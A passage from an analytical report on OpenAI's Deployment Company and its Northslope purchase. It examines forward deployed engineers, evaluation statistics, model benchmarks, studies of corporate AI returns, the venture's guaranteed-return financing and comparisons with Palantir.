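| Low | 80 | 28 (35%) | $14.00 | An accountant |

The system is wrong on 9.2% of receipts, which on its own would be a reason to check every one. Splitting the receipts by confidence lets the system handle 60% of them without human review. The engineers have to measure the error rate in each group, since high-confidence answers can still be wrong quite often.

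The same arithmetic is far less favourable for a bank loan. If a check costs $50 and a bad decision costs $20,000, the system has to be wrong less than 0.25% of the time. Roughly 60 test cases without an error are enough to be fairly sure that the error rate is below 5%, but getting the same assurance for 0.25% takes about 1,200. A golden set of a few dozen examples can therefore justify automating decisions where mistakes cost little, but not loan approvals.

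Jarvis has a much quicker test for whether an idea is worth pursuing. He tries it ten times, and if it works seven or eight times, he expects it to work in production. This seems fine for choosing what to build, but seven successes in ten could come from a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Teams often give the system more freedom in stages. ZenML describes an agent for a European semiconductor company whose engineers arrived each morning to hundreds of bugs from overnight tests. At first, the agent only investigated the bugs and wrote up the likely causes. Once the engineers trusted it, OpenAI's team let it attempt repairs, test them and submit the code for review. Because an agent can reach the right answer by luck, the team judged it partly by comparing its actions with the sequence of 20 or more that a human expert would take.

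Testing continues after launch. The team samples real cases, sends the doubtful ones to experts and adds their answers to the test set. It should also rerun the whole set before switching models, because a model that is better overall can be worse at a customer's specific task.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The most specific result for OpenAI's FDEs in the Journal's 31 July story comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank. Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, said that BBVA's team had worked on an AI application for credit-risk analysis for months before an OpenAI engineer helped. The engineer proposed a new design that included a group of agents to check other agents' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, the Journal reports.

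A checking agent can help because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. One agent might draft an assessment of a borrower while another compares every figure in the draft with the borrower's accounts and sends back any that don't match. This works less well when both agents use the same model, since they may misread the accounts in the same way.

The published account omits most of what a reader needs to judge the improvement, including the number of test cases. Going from 60% to 80% on 20 cases means four more right answers, which could easily be luck, but luck would be a very unlikely explanation with 500 cases. The account also doesn't separate the effect of the checking agents from that of the rest of the redesign.

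There is also no definition of accuracy, which could matter even more. Suppose the original tool assessed 100 borrowers and got 60 right. If checking agents then held back 25 of the 40 wrong answers and passed those borrowers to an analyst, the tool would be right on 60 of the remaining 75, or 80%. That would be useful to the bank, but the number of borrowers the tool got right would still be 60.

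The story also omits the consequences of the errors. A tool that is wrong one time in five could still save an analyst time by preparing a first draft. Letting it decide on loans by itself would be reckless, and nothing in the story suggests that BBVA does this.

BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company and describes itself as a flagship OpenAI client, so it has reasons to speak well of the work. But it also disclosed that its own team was stuck below 60% and that the improved tool still gets a fifth of its answers wrong, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to flatter its partner. The rough size of the gain is believable, but it comes from one OpenAI engineer's work on one application and doesn't show what the Deployment Company achieves.

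### Slower and less complete results elsewhere

Forward deployed engineers can keep working for months after the software runs. In 2023, OpenAI's engineers and Morgan Stanley built an assistant that searches the bank's own research for its financial advisers. According to ZenML, the technical system took six to eight weeks, and pilots and corrections to make it good enough for advisers to trust took another four months. A secondhand summary on Wordspike puts the first pilot at nine months.

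Advisers rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and invented content. The team found problems with the search and added citations so users could check the sources. The bank relied on people to grade the answers because a standard automatic measure of text similarity did not work well enough. It also built a set of 500 questions to detect whether a change had made the assistant worse. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that the bank ran such tests daily.

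OpenAI says more than 98% of adviser teams now use the assistant. This is good evidence that they find it useful, but it does not measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, and a team could presumably count as a user even if only some of its members use it. A related tool drafts write-ups of client meetings, which Morgan Stanley's advisers review and adjust before finalising.

By late 2025, OpenAI's group had delivered ten applications at the European semiconductor company and was saving 20–30% of engineers' effort in the first divisions, against a target of 50%, ZenML reports. Jarvis told Md Nur about a chip-design workflow, probably at the same company, that fell from six weeks to one day. Both figures can be right, because that workflow may be a small part of an engineer's work.

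Sometimes the model itself is the limit. OpenAI's engineers have been helping a Japanese customer move old applications to newer technology. Migrating a single system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As Ojstersek describes it, an FDE may spend one day asking the payments team what the new system must get right, the next turning the answers into tests, and another writing the migration code. The model kept making simple mistakes. The engineers could tell OpenAI's researchers which kinds of task it failed at, such as particular translations into Java from the old programming language COBOL, and ask for more training examples. An outside integrator would have much less influence over the next model. But retraining takes time, and until a better model arrives, the customer depends on the tests and the people who wrote them to catch mistakes before they reach a payments system.

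## Are companies held back by the models or by putting them to work?

In the Japanese migration, OpenAI's engineers were waiting for a better model. Such cases are exceptions under the usual explanation for the Northslope purchase, which is that the leading models have become hard to tell apart and that companies get little out of AI because they struggle to put it to work. Axios called the models "increasingly comparable" and concluded that it is harder to win on performance alone. AI labs call the difference between what models can do and what organisations get them to do the "deployment gap".

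Either claim could be true without the other. If the best models were identical but none was reliable enough for a bank's work, the bank might gain more from waiting for the next release than from hiring engineers. And a lab with a clearly better model might still need engineers to get customers using it.

### How alike are the leading models?

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's new model third.

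| Model | Developer | Score, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |

Four points separate the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Muse Wonder is 21 points behind the leader. If we loosely treat the score as a share of the available marks, Gemini 4 Neon loses about 11% more marks than Fable 5.2, and Muse Wonder loses about 60% more. Many customers wouldn't notice Gemini 4 Neon's gap, but most would notice Muse Wonder's. So the claim holds for the top three labs but not for the whole field.

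This was more widely true when the Deployment Company signed the deal. Nine days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was three points below Fable 5. Both models cost roughly a third as much per task as Fable 5.

Some of that closeness came from the choice of tests. In late October Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers made up most of the index. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so the older scores may have overstated the abilities of some trailing models. The new tests also cover somewhat different work, which could explain part of the change.

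An earlier revision had the opposite effect on the top models. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis scored it five points below Claude Fable 5.1. After Artificial Analysis swapped in two tests, both models scored 53. A lead of a few points therefore depends as much on the choice of tests as on the models.

The research group Epoch AI combines a different set of benchmarks into its own index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the best closed model could do a customer's task last spring, an open-weight model can probably do it now.

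The models' performance also varies more by task than their overall scores suggest. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Two banks could sensibly choose different models if one wants legal documents reviewed and the other wants old code rewritten.

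How a customer sets up a model can matter more than which leading model it picks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for one model at five effort settings, which control how long it works on a problem. From the lowest setting to the highest, its score rises from 43 to 57 and its time per task from about 3 minutes to 19. That 14-point range is more than three times the gap between the best models of the top three labs. Choosing the right setting for each step of a workflow is the kind of decision a forward deployed engineer makes.

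The leading models also differ in price. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 score within a point of one another as coding agents, but Artificial Analysis puts their average cost per task at $6.86, $12.61 and $15.47 respectively.

### Do companies buy the highest-scoring model?

There is little direct evidence, and the circumstantial evidence is mixed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* says enterprises don't buy "benchmark trophies", but gives no purchasing data.

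OpenAI's sales to businesses grew very quickly in the third quarter of 2026 although its best model was behind Anthropic's in both July and September, so having the top model evidently wasn't necessary for that growth. Anthropic, which led the index in July, September and November, gets roughly 80% of its revenue from enterprises, according to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint, despite having put less into forward deployed engineers than OpenAI. That high share could mean that performance still sells models, but it could also mean that Anthropic never had many consumer customers.

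Companies have good reasons to pay limited attention to rank. The top-ranked model changes within weeks, while a large company may spend months on security review and contracts. Artificial Analysis says that only a quarter of the index tests office work, and warns that the index may not apply to every use. The tests also miss things that users notice. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative because the model often misjudges what the user wants, even though it solves very hard problems.

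OpenAI may be acting because it expects models to become interchangeable, even if they aren't yet. Emma Rowand of the investment firm Activant Capital told Barron's that the labs are fighting to get inside companies "before the models commoditize". On that view, a lab with a good model should acquire engineers while its model still helps it win customers.

### The 95% figure

The most quoted evidence for the deployment gap is that 95% of companies see no return on AI. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a research project at the MIT Media Lab. Barron's still cited the figure in November 2026, when the models the report covered were several generations old.

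The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land. None of these is a random sample. Companies choose which projects to disclose, and leaders who go to conferences differ from those who don't.

A custom or specialised tool counted as a success if it got past the pilot stage and its users or executives said it had brought a marked, lasting gain in productivity or profit. The researchers relied on interviews for this and didn't check company accounts. If the 5% success rate is based on the 52 organisations interviewed, only two or three succeeded. Even if the sample were random, three successes in 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

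A bigger problem is that the famous 95% failure rate includes companies that never ran a pilot. MIT NANDA reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot got a tool into production, which is still disappointing.

The report was also inconsistent about whether it was counting organisations or pilots. Its opening sentence says that 95% of organisations get no return. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage, in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" earn millions. If one of a company's twenty pilots earned millions, the company would count as a success by the first measure, but 95% of its pilots would count as failures by the second.

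The headline figure also leaves out much of the AI use at these companies. Fortune (2025) reports that staff at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. If an analyst used a personal account to finish a report an hour early, the time saved did not count as a return on the company's formal AI spending. This unofficial use suggests that people found the models useful without any engineer's help, at least for small tasks.

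Barron's says that researchers blame implementation. The MIT team's own explanation was a "learning gap": most of the systems didn't retain feedback or adapt to their context. Engineers can work around that by storing corrections and feeding them back to the model, but it is at least partly a weakness of the technology. (Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended agents that remember and learn, so the team had some interest in this diagnosis.)

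The report is decent evidence that many corporate AI projects were stalling in the first half of 2025, but it can't support a figure as precise as 95%. It also provides little evidence about whether better engineering would have saved them.

### What larger studies found

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI, and in early 2026 just under a fifth said they did. The survey is official and representative, but most of the firms it counts are small, and it measures use rather than benefit. In an earlier round, the most common reason firms gave for not planning to use AI was that it didn't apply to their business. That may be true of a plumbing company with six employees, and sending it an engineer would waste money.

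Surveys of executives address the question more directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 12% of 4,454 chief executives said AI had both raised revenue and lowered costs over the past year, and 56% said it had done neither. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortfall.

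In McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, 61% reported that AI had no effect on their company's operating profit. These figures and MIT's 95% can't be read as a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question. But they all show that a large share of companies, and probably most, had little financial benefit to report by early 2026.

Executives may also fail to notice a real benefit. A company with $1 billion in sales and $50 million in profit might use AI tools that save $2 million of staff time a year. If the staff use that time to answer emails more carefully, profit doesn't change. If the company turns the whole saving into profit, profit rises by 4%, which one bad month could hide.

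A statistical study of companies' results can detect gains that executives miss. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 12,000 European firms. More productive firms adopt AI sooner, so simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its effect. The researchers tried to remove this bias by predicting European firms' exposure to AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, without reducing employment. The gains were larger in firms that spent more on staff training, software and data.

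That last result is the best support here for the deployment gap, because it links the return on AI to what a company does alongside adopting it. But the estimate is valid only if American adoption affects European firms' productivity solely through their own use of AI, which could be false for an industry that is booming on both continents.

All of these studies predate the models in the table. They describe what companies got from much weaker models, mostly used as assistants, and returns could be considerably higher now.

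### Other explanations for small returns

Even a strong model can be too unreliable for a long task, because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the whole job correctly only 67% of the time. A better model, right 99.5% of the time, would finish correctly 90% of the time. Engineers could instead add checks that catch half of the first model's mistakes, which would raise its success rate to 82%. Since either change helps, a failed project often has no single cause, and managers could reasonably disagree about whether to blame the model or the missing checks.

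The models are still quite unreliable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch does demanding research, so this doesn't show that the models would fail at simpler work such as processing invoices. When GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis. Engineers can reduce the damage by giving the model the right documents and making it cite them, as they did at Morgan Stanley, but a model that declined to answer instead of guessing would need less of this work.

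Newer models don't improve at everything. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor overall but three points lower as a coding agent, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers about code. Teams should rerun their own tests before switching models to catch drops like this.

Even when a model can do a job, it can cost too much to run. Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes for an average task in the index. These are large tasks, and the price is trivial if the model replaces a day of a lawyer's time. But if an office worker on $30 an hour could do the job in ten minutes, the worker costs $5, which is less than the model even before anyone checks its answer. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Costs are falling quickly, though. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score GPT-6 Astra had at its September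 release, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Nuthalapati (2026), in *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models*, argues that companies are held back by their own data and processes. He cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear results and weak controls, and notes that the AI itself isn't on the list. But Gartner's reasons fit weak models about as well as unprepared companies, since a model that needs three attempts at a task raises costs and one that succeeds unpredictably produces unclear results. He also cites Gartner's finding that 63% of companies either don't manage their data as AI requires or aren't sure that they do. This is better evidence for his view, though the "not sure" answers make it hard to say how many companies have a problem.

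Companies may also still be early in adopting AI. Economists call inventions such as electricity general-purpose technologies, because they are useful across the economy once businesses reorganise around them. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919, but the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s. As Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), early adopters often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout. Most of the gain came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work.

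During such a reorganisation, measured productivity can even fall, because companies are paying for training and redesign that haven't yet produced anything. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American manufacturers that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. This explanation supports the case for the Deployment Company, whose engineers are supposed to redesign the work along with the software. But it also implies that returns will be poor for a while even when the engineers do everything right.

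### Does outside help raise the success rate?

MIT NANDA reported that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools that companies built themselves. That difference alone doesn't show that hiring help doubles the chance of deployment, though firms that sell implementation work have an interest in reading it that way.

The MIT result may only reflect differences between companies that hire a partner and companies that don't. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies hire a partner, 100 don't, and each runs one project. Projects succeed 80% of the time at companies with tidy data and 20% of the time at companies with messy data, with or without a partner. If 80 of the companies with a partner have tidy data and only 20 of the others do, 68 projects will succeed in the first group and 32 in the second. That is close to the MIT result, even though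 the partners contribute nothing. Companies that can afford a partner may well also have larger budgets and more committed managers.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of outside help. BBVA's credit-risk team had worked on its tool for months before an OpenAI engineer helped. If companies mostly ask for help with their hardest projects, partners could do excellent work and still have an ordinary success rate. The MIT comparison can't distinguish these possibilities. It also counted buying a supplier's adaptable product as a "partnership", which is different from having engineers on site for six months.

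The cleanest evidence comes from outside AI. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with large Indian textile firms. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every participating plant. At a randomly chosen group of plants, they stayed four more months to help managers carry out the recommendations, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year, relative to plants that got only the diagnosis.

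Random choice removes the selection problem, and comparing advice alone with advice plus hands-on help is close to the comparison that matters here. The result suggests that advice can be worth far more when it comes with hands-on help. But the experiment covered only 17 firms, the help was free, and the plants were starting from very basic management. A multinational bank has fewer easy improvements of that kind left to make, although its data may be as disorganised as a textile plant's storeroom.

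The case for better implementation is therefore fairly strong, since the European study links gains to training and data, and the Indian experiment shows that hands-on help can cause gains. The evidence for embedding a model maker's engineers is much weaker, because none of these studies compares forward deployed engineers with training a company's own staff, hiring an independent firm or buying a finished product. The main support for embedding comes from individual projects such as BBVA's and the plausible argument that engineers learn things on site that they would miss in a meeting.

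Results from the labs' own hiring will take time to appear. Barron's counted about 800 forward deployed engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-November 2026, including those from recent acquisitions. Most had joined within the previous year, which means many of their first projects can barely have affected customers' annual accounts.

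## Who pays for the purchase, and how could it earn the money back?

The Deployment Company's investors are paying for engineers whose results may take years to show. In May, OpenAI said the business would start with more than $4 billion to spend on expanding and buying other firms. If the Deployment Company is paying cash for Northslope, the money presumably comes from that sum. TPG, a private-equity firm, leads the 19 investors. Private-equity firms buy companies, mostly with other people's money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Several consultancies also invested. Brookfield, one of the three co-leaders, said its share was $500 million, about an eighth of the total (Brookfield, 2026).

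Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* reports that the investors valued the business at $10 billion before their money went in. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported the same figure in March, before the venture existed. So the $10 billion was mostly a price for OpenAI's technology, its name and the customers these might attract. If the investors had bought ordinary shares, their $4 billion would have given them about 29% of a $14 billion company, which fits OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority.

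OpenAI reportedly put in an initial $500 million in cash too, with an option to add $1 billion later, according to Quartz, which cited the Financial Times and Reuters. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* describes the option as up to $1.5 billion, which may be the total for both payments. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any contribution from OpenAI, and there is no report that it has used the option. Even $500 million is less than 4% of $14 billion, so OpenAI got nearly all of its stake for something other than cash. It also reportedly holds super-voting shares, which carry extra votes and would let it keep control if its stake shrank.

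### Tomoro and any later purchases

The Deployment Company first bought Tomoro, which The Next Web describes as an OpenAI-aligned consultancy from the start, with customers that included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. Northslope was less close to OpenAI, because its engineers had built their business on another company's software.

The Tomoro purchase has very probably closed. Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI on the British side of the deal, writes that the deal "brought" about 150 people into the Deployment Company. An earlier notice from another of OpenAI's law firms, Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, said that it "will bring" them. Neither firm gives a closing date. According to 赵's summary, the Wall Street Journal story of 31 July also treats Tomoro's staff as having arrived, but it treats Northslope's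 staff the same way, only three weeks after that deal was announced.

There was no public sign of a third purchase by early December 2026.

### The guaranteed return

Axios reported that the investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither term. The Financial Times reported, and Quartz repeated, that OpenAI has committed to 17.5% a year for five years.

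The evidence that OpenAI offered such a return is good. Reuters reported the offer in March, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI is reportedly offering 17.5% guaranteed returns to attract private equity investment* (2026). The evidence about the final contract is weaker, because Reuters could not confirm the terms reported by the Financial Times, according to The Decoder, and TPG declined to comment on them to Private Equity Wire. It is still unconfirmed how long the guarantee lasts, whether the return compounds, and who has to pay if the Deployment Company can't.

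The first two make a difference of billions of dollars:

| Meaning of "17.5%" | What $4 billion must become |
| --- | --- |
| 17.5% a year for five years, compounding yearly | $8.96 billion |
| 17.5% a year for five years, without compounding | $7.5 billion |
| 17.5% in total over five years | $4.7 billion |

The last reading is unlikely, since it works out at only 3.3% a year, and nobody would have called that generous.

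The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* describes the guarantee as a minimum return on preferred equity, backed by OpenAI. Holders of preferred equity are paid before ordinary shareholders. That priority alone would protect the investors only up to the value of the Deployment Company. With the guarantee, they could also claim any shortfall from OpenAI.

Suppose that the return compounds, the company has no debts, and the investors can take either the guaranteed sum or a 29% share, whichever is larger. The outcomes after five years would be:

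| Value of the Deployment Company | Investors receive | OpenAI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | $8.96 billion with OpenAI's guarantee, $5 billion without | Owes $3.96 billion with the guarantee, gets nothing without |
| $10 billion | $8.96 billion | Keeps $1.04 billion |
| $20 billion | $8.96 billion | Keeps $11.04 billion |
| $40 billion | Up to $11.4 billion, depending on the cap | Keeps at least $28.6 billion |

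In the second row, the company has lost more than a quarter of its $14 billion value, but the investors have still more than doubled their money. The cap starts to matter only if the company is worth more than about $31 billion, because a 29% share would then be worth more than the guaranteed sum. The level of the cap is not public.

These terms also make the $10 billion valuation poor evidence of what the Deployment Company is worth. If the investors had valued the business at $5 billion, the same money would have bought 44% of it, but their guaranteed sum would not have changed. With that much protection, they had little reason to haggle over the valuation.

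The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) criticises the arrangement for resembling debt, and the resemblance is strong. At a 17.5% return, it would be expensive debt, since The Hans India's *OpenAI Woos Private Equity with 17.5% Returns and Early AI Access* puts the usual guarantee in similar deals below 10%. But a bank would not have brought customers. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so part of the 17.5% is probably payment for introductions.

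At least two firms declined the offer, according to The Hans India. Some asked why they should invest when they could buy OpenAI's tools, The Tech Portal reports, and some doubted that the ventures would earn enough to cover both their upfront costs and the promised returns. OpenAI's guarantee addresses that last doubt only if OpenAI can pay, and in March The Hans India cited internal projections that the company could lose about $14 billion in 2026.

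If the Financial Times reported the terms correctly and returns compound yearly, every $100 million of investors' money spent on Northslope has to grow to $224 million after five years. If the Deployment Company is paying in its own shares, Northslope's owners would bear some of the investors' risk.

### Fees alone are unlikely to be enough

The Deployment Company had not disclosed its prices when WinBuzzer (2026) covered the launch, so any calculation of its profits rests on assumptions. One engineer might cost $300,000 a year, including the median salary of $181,000, payroll taxes, benefits, travel, managers and idle weeks between projects. If customers pay $400,000 a year for that engineer, the Deployment Company makes $100,000, a 25% margin that would be respectable for a consultancy.

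With 250 engineers, the profit is $25 million a year. The investors' guaranteed return starts at $700 million a year, which is 17.5% of $4 billion. Earning that much would take 7,000 engineers at the same profit per engineer.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Deployment Company, which has only just started. The unspent part of the $4 billion earns interest, and investors can also profit by selling their stake in a growing business. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, expects the market for AI services to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, 赵 reports. TPG is an investor in the company and has an interest in that forecast, but even a small share of such a market would support several thousand engineers. Still, the fees of a few hundred people can't produce the promised return, so the business has to grow enormously, earn money from something besides the engineers' time, or rely on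 OpenAI.

### A project that loses money and still pays

The obvious other source of money is the model. An application that reads every supplier's email or checks every loan file uses a model all day, and the customer pays for that use long after the engineers have left. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Four engineers for one year, at $300,000 each | −$1.2 million |
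| Fee paid by the customer | +$0.9 million |
| **Result of the engineering work** | **−$0.3 million** |
| Extra spending on OpenAI's models: $0.6 million a year for three years | $1.8 million |
| Share OpenAI keeps after computing costs: 50% | +$0.9 million |
| **Result for OpenAI and the Deployment Company together** | **+$0.6 million** |

The engineering work loses $300,000, but OpenAI still makes a profit on the customer overall. The two businesses together would break even if the project added $200,000 a year to the customer's spending on models.

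The engineers can take credit only for extra spending. If the customer was going to spend $400,000 a year on OpenAI's models anyway, that money doesn't count toward earning back the purchase. According to 赵, the Deployment Company is giving priority to companies that have worked with OpenAI for a long time. These customers are the easiest to win, but also the most likely to have increased their spending without help.

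Falling prices are another risk. Between September and November, the cost of matching GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about 85%. If the extra spending in the example fell by the same proportion, it would be $90,000 a year, OpenAI would keep $135,000 over three years, and the project would lose $165,000 overall. Customers often use more of something when it gets cheaper, so spending would probably fall by less. But a business that prices its engineers below cost today needs customers to spend enough on models over the next several years to cover the loss.

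Reusing code makes projects more profitable regardless of model prices. If Jarvis's 50% rule of thumb meant halving the engineers' time, a later project would cost $600,000 and make a $300,000 profit on the same $900,000 fee, instead of a loss. The real saving would be smaller, because the team would still have to interview staff, get access to data and test the system at each new customer.

The contract determines who benefits from the saving. A customer that pays by the hour gets a smaller bill. Northslope, which says it doesn't bill by the hour, would keep the difference until competitors forced its prices down. Its ability to keep that money may be one of the more valuable things the Deployment Company is buying, if Northslope's reusable parts are as substantial as it suggests.

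### Two owners who want different things

In the example, the Deployment Company takes the loss and OpenAI gets the gain. OpenAI can accept this because it owns most of the Deployment Company and keeps all the revenue from its models. The outside investors own part of the Deployment Company, but no public information shows that they get a share of the model revenue its projects generate. They would want higher fees, while OpenAI might prefer low fees for engineers and more use of its models.

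The guarantee could partly solve this conflict, because an investor who is sure of 17.5% has less reason to object when the company it invested in charges little for work that benefits its parent. This is an inference from the reported terms, and there could be a simpler solution, such as a commission on model sales. The law firm Ropes & Gray says it advised Advent, Bain and Brookfield on separate "commercial agreements", which might cover how revenue is divided, but their contents aren't public.

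### Is this just consulting?

The standard criticism, reported in the Barron's article that Mint carried, is that embedded engineers pull AI labs into expensive, labour-intensive consulting. A software company can supply another copy of its product at almost no cost, while a consultancy that wants twice the revenue needs roughly twice the staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic* adds that AI companies already have thinner margins than other software companies, because every use of a model requires computing power, and that guaranteed returns would reduce those margins further.

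Luke Morison, an analyst at the investment bank Canaccord Genuity, told Barron's that the ventures still make sense, because deployment is a main bottleneck to AI adoption and the labs can build capacity with outsiders' capital. This does protect the labs' own cash at the start. But if OpenAI has guaranteed the investors' return, it has taken back much of the risk.

Defenders of the model usually point to Palantir, whose early accounts were not encouraging. In 2019, 16 years after it was founded, Palantir lost $580 million on revenue of $743 million, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 67%, closer to a software company's than a consultancy's. That margin excluded the cost of staff who ran pilots for potential customers, which Palantir counted under sales and marketing. Sales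 and marketing cost another $450 million, and together with direct costs used up 93% of revenue, before any spending on research or administration.

Palantir often ran those pilots at little or no charge and, as in the example above, expected to recover the money as customers expanded their use of its software. The approach eventually paid off for Palantir, which made its first annual profit in 2023. In 2025, it earned about $1.6 billion on revenue of about $4.5 billion, with a gross margin above 80%.

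The critics are wrong that embedding engineers condemns a company to consulting margins, but Palantir's record is less reassuring for the Deployment Company's investors. Palantir took 20 years to make an annual profit, and the investors' guarantee reportedly runs for five. Palantir also owned the software its engineers kept improving, and could sell each improvement to the next customer at little extra cost. OpenAI's equivalent is its model, which costs money every time someone uses it and has close competitors.

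Palantir is also one unusually successful company. Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built custom AI systems for large businesses, raised about $257 million and sold itself to the software company ServiceNow in 2020 for a reported $230 million. It had good researchers and well-known customers, but struggled to turn individual projects into products. OpenAI's odds are better because it already has a product that sells, which Element AI never really had, but these two cases can't show how much better.

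### Will AI agents take over the engineers' work?

The Deployment Company is acquiring people to do work that AI is getting better at. Palantir already offers an agent called AI FDE, named after the job of forward deployed engineer. A user describes what they want in ordinary language, and the agent does the work in Foundry. It can write programs that clean and combine data, or add objects and links to the ontology. It works within the user's permissions.

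In the rocket factory from the earlier example, such an agent could probably build most of the valve application once someone had described it. It could connect the purchase orders to the build schedule and write the code that calculates the delay. It would have more trouble finding out that the storeroom's records are wrong every Friday, or that the manager of Engine B never gives up a valve without a phone call. Those facts often aren't in any system, and people may not volunteer them to an agent.

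Faster coding may also save less time than expected. Building took only six to eight of the roughly 24 weeks that Morgan Stanley's assistant needed. If agents had cut the building time by 80%, the project would still have taken about 18 to 19 weeks. Agents can help with testing too, so the true saving could be larger, but a bank's advisers would still need time to trust a new tool.

Agents could raise or lower the Deployment Company's profits. An engineer who can handle three customers instead of one is worth much more to the company if fees don't fall. But fees may fall, because competitors will have similar agents. Some customers will also find that their own staff can do the job with an agent, without outside engineers. Palantir has a good reason to encourage this, since it earns money from its platform no matter who builds on it.

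A large headcount is therefore probably a poor measure of Northslope's value. Engineers whose main strength is programming quickly in Foundry will lose some of their advantage. Those who are good at finding out what a customer needs should become more productive, but they also have the best chance of starting a competitor.

### Did the engineers drive OpenAI's growth?

OpenAI's recent sales may be the best argument that the approach already pays. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a Wall Street Journal conference in early November that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and now made up most of the company's revenue. Barron's wrote that investment in forward deployed engineers had "helped transform" OpenAI's business.

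Brockman's two statements are consistent. If consumer sales had stayed level, a doubling would have made enterprise revenue the majority as long as it started at more than a third of the total. But he gave no dollar figures, and in the remarks that Barron's quoted, he credited "all the investments that we'd been making up to that date", while Barron's itself made the connection to the engineers.

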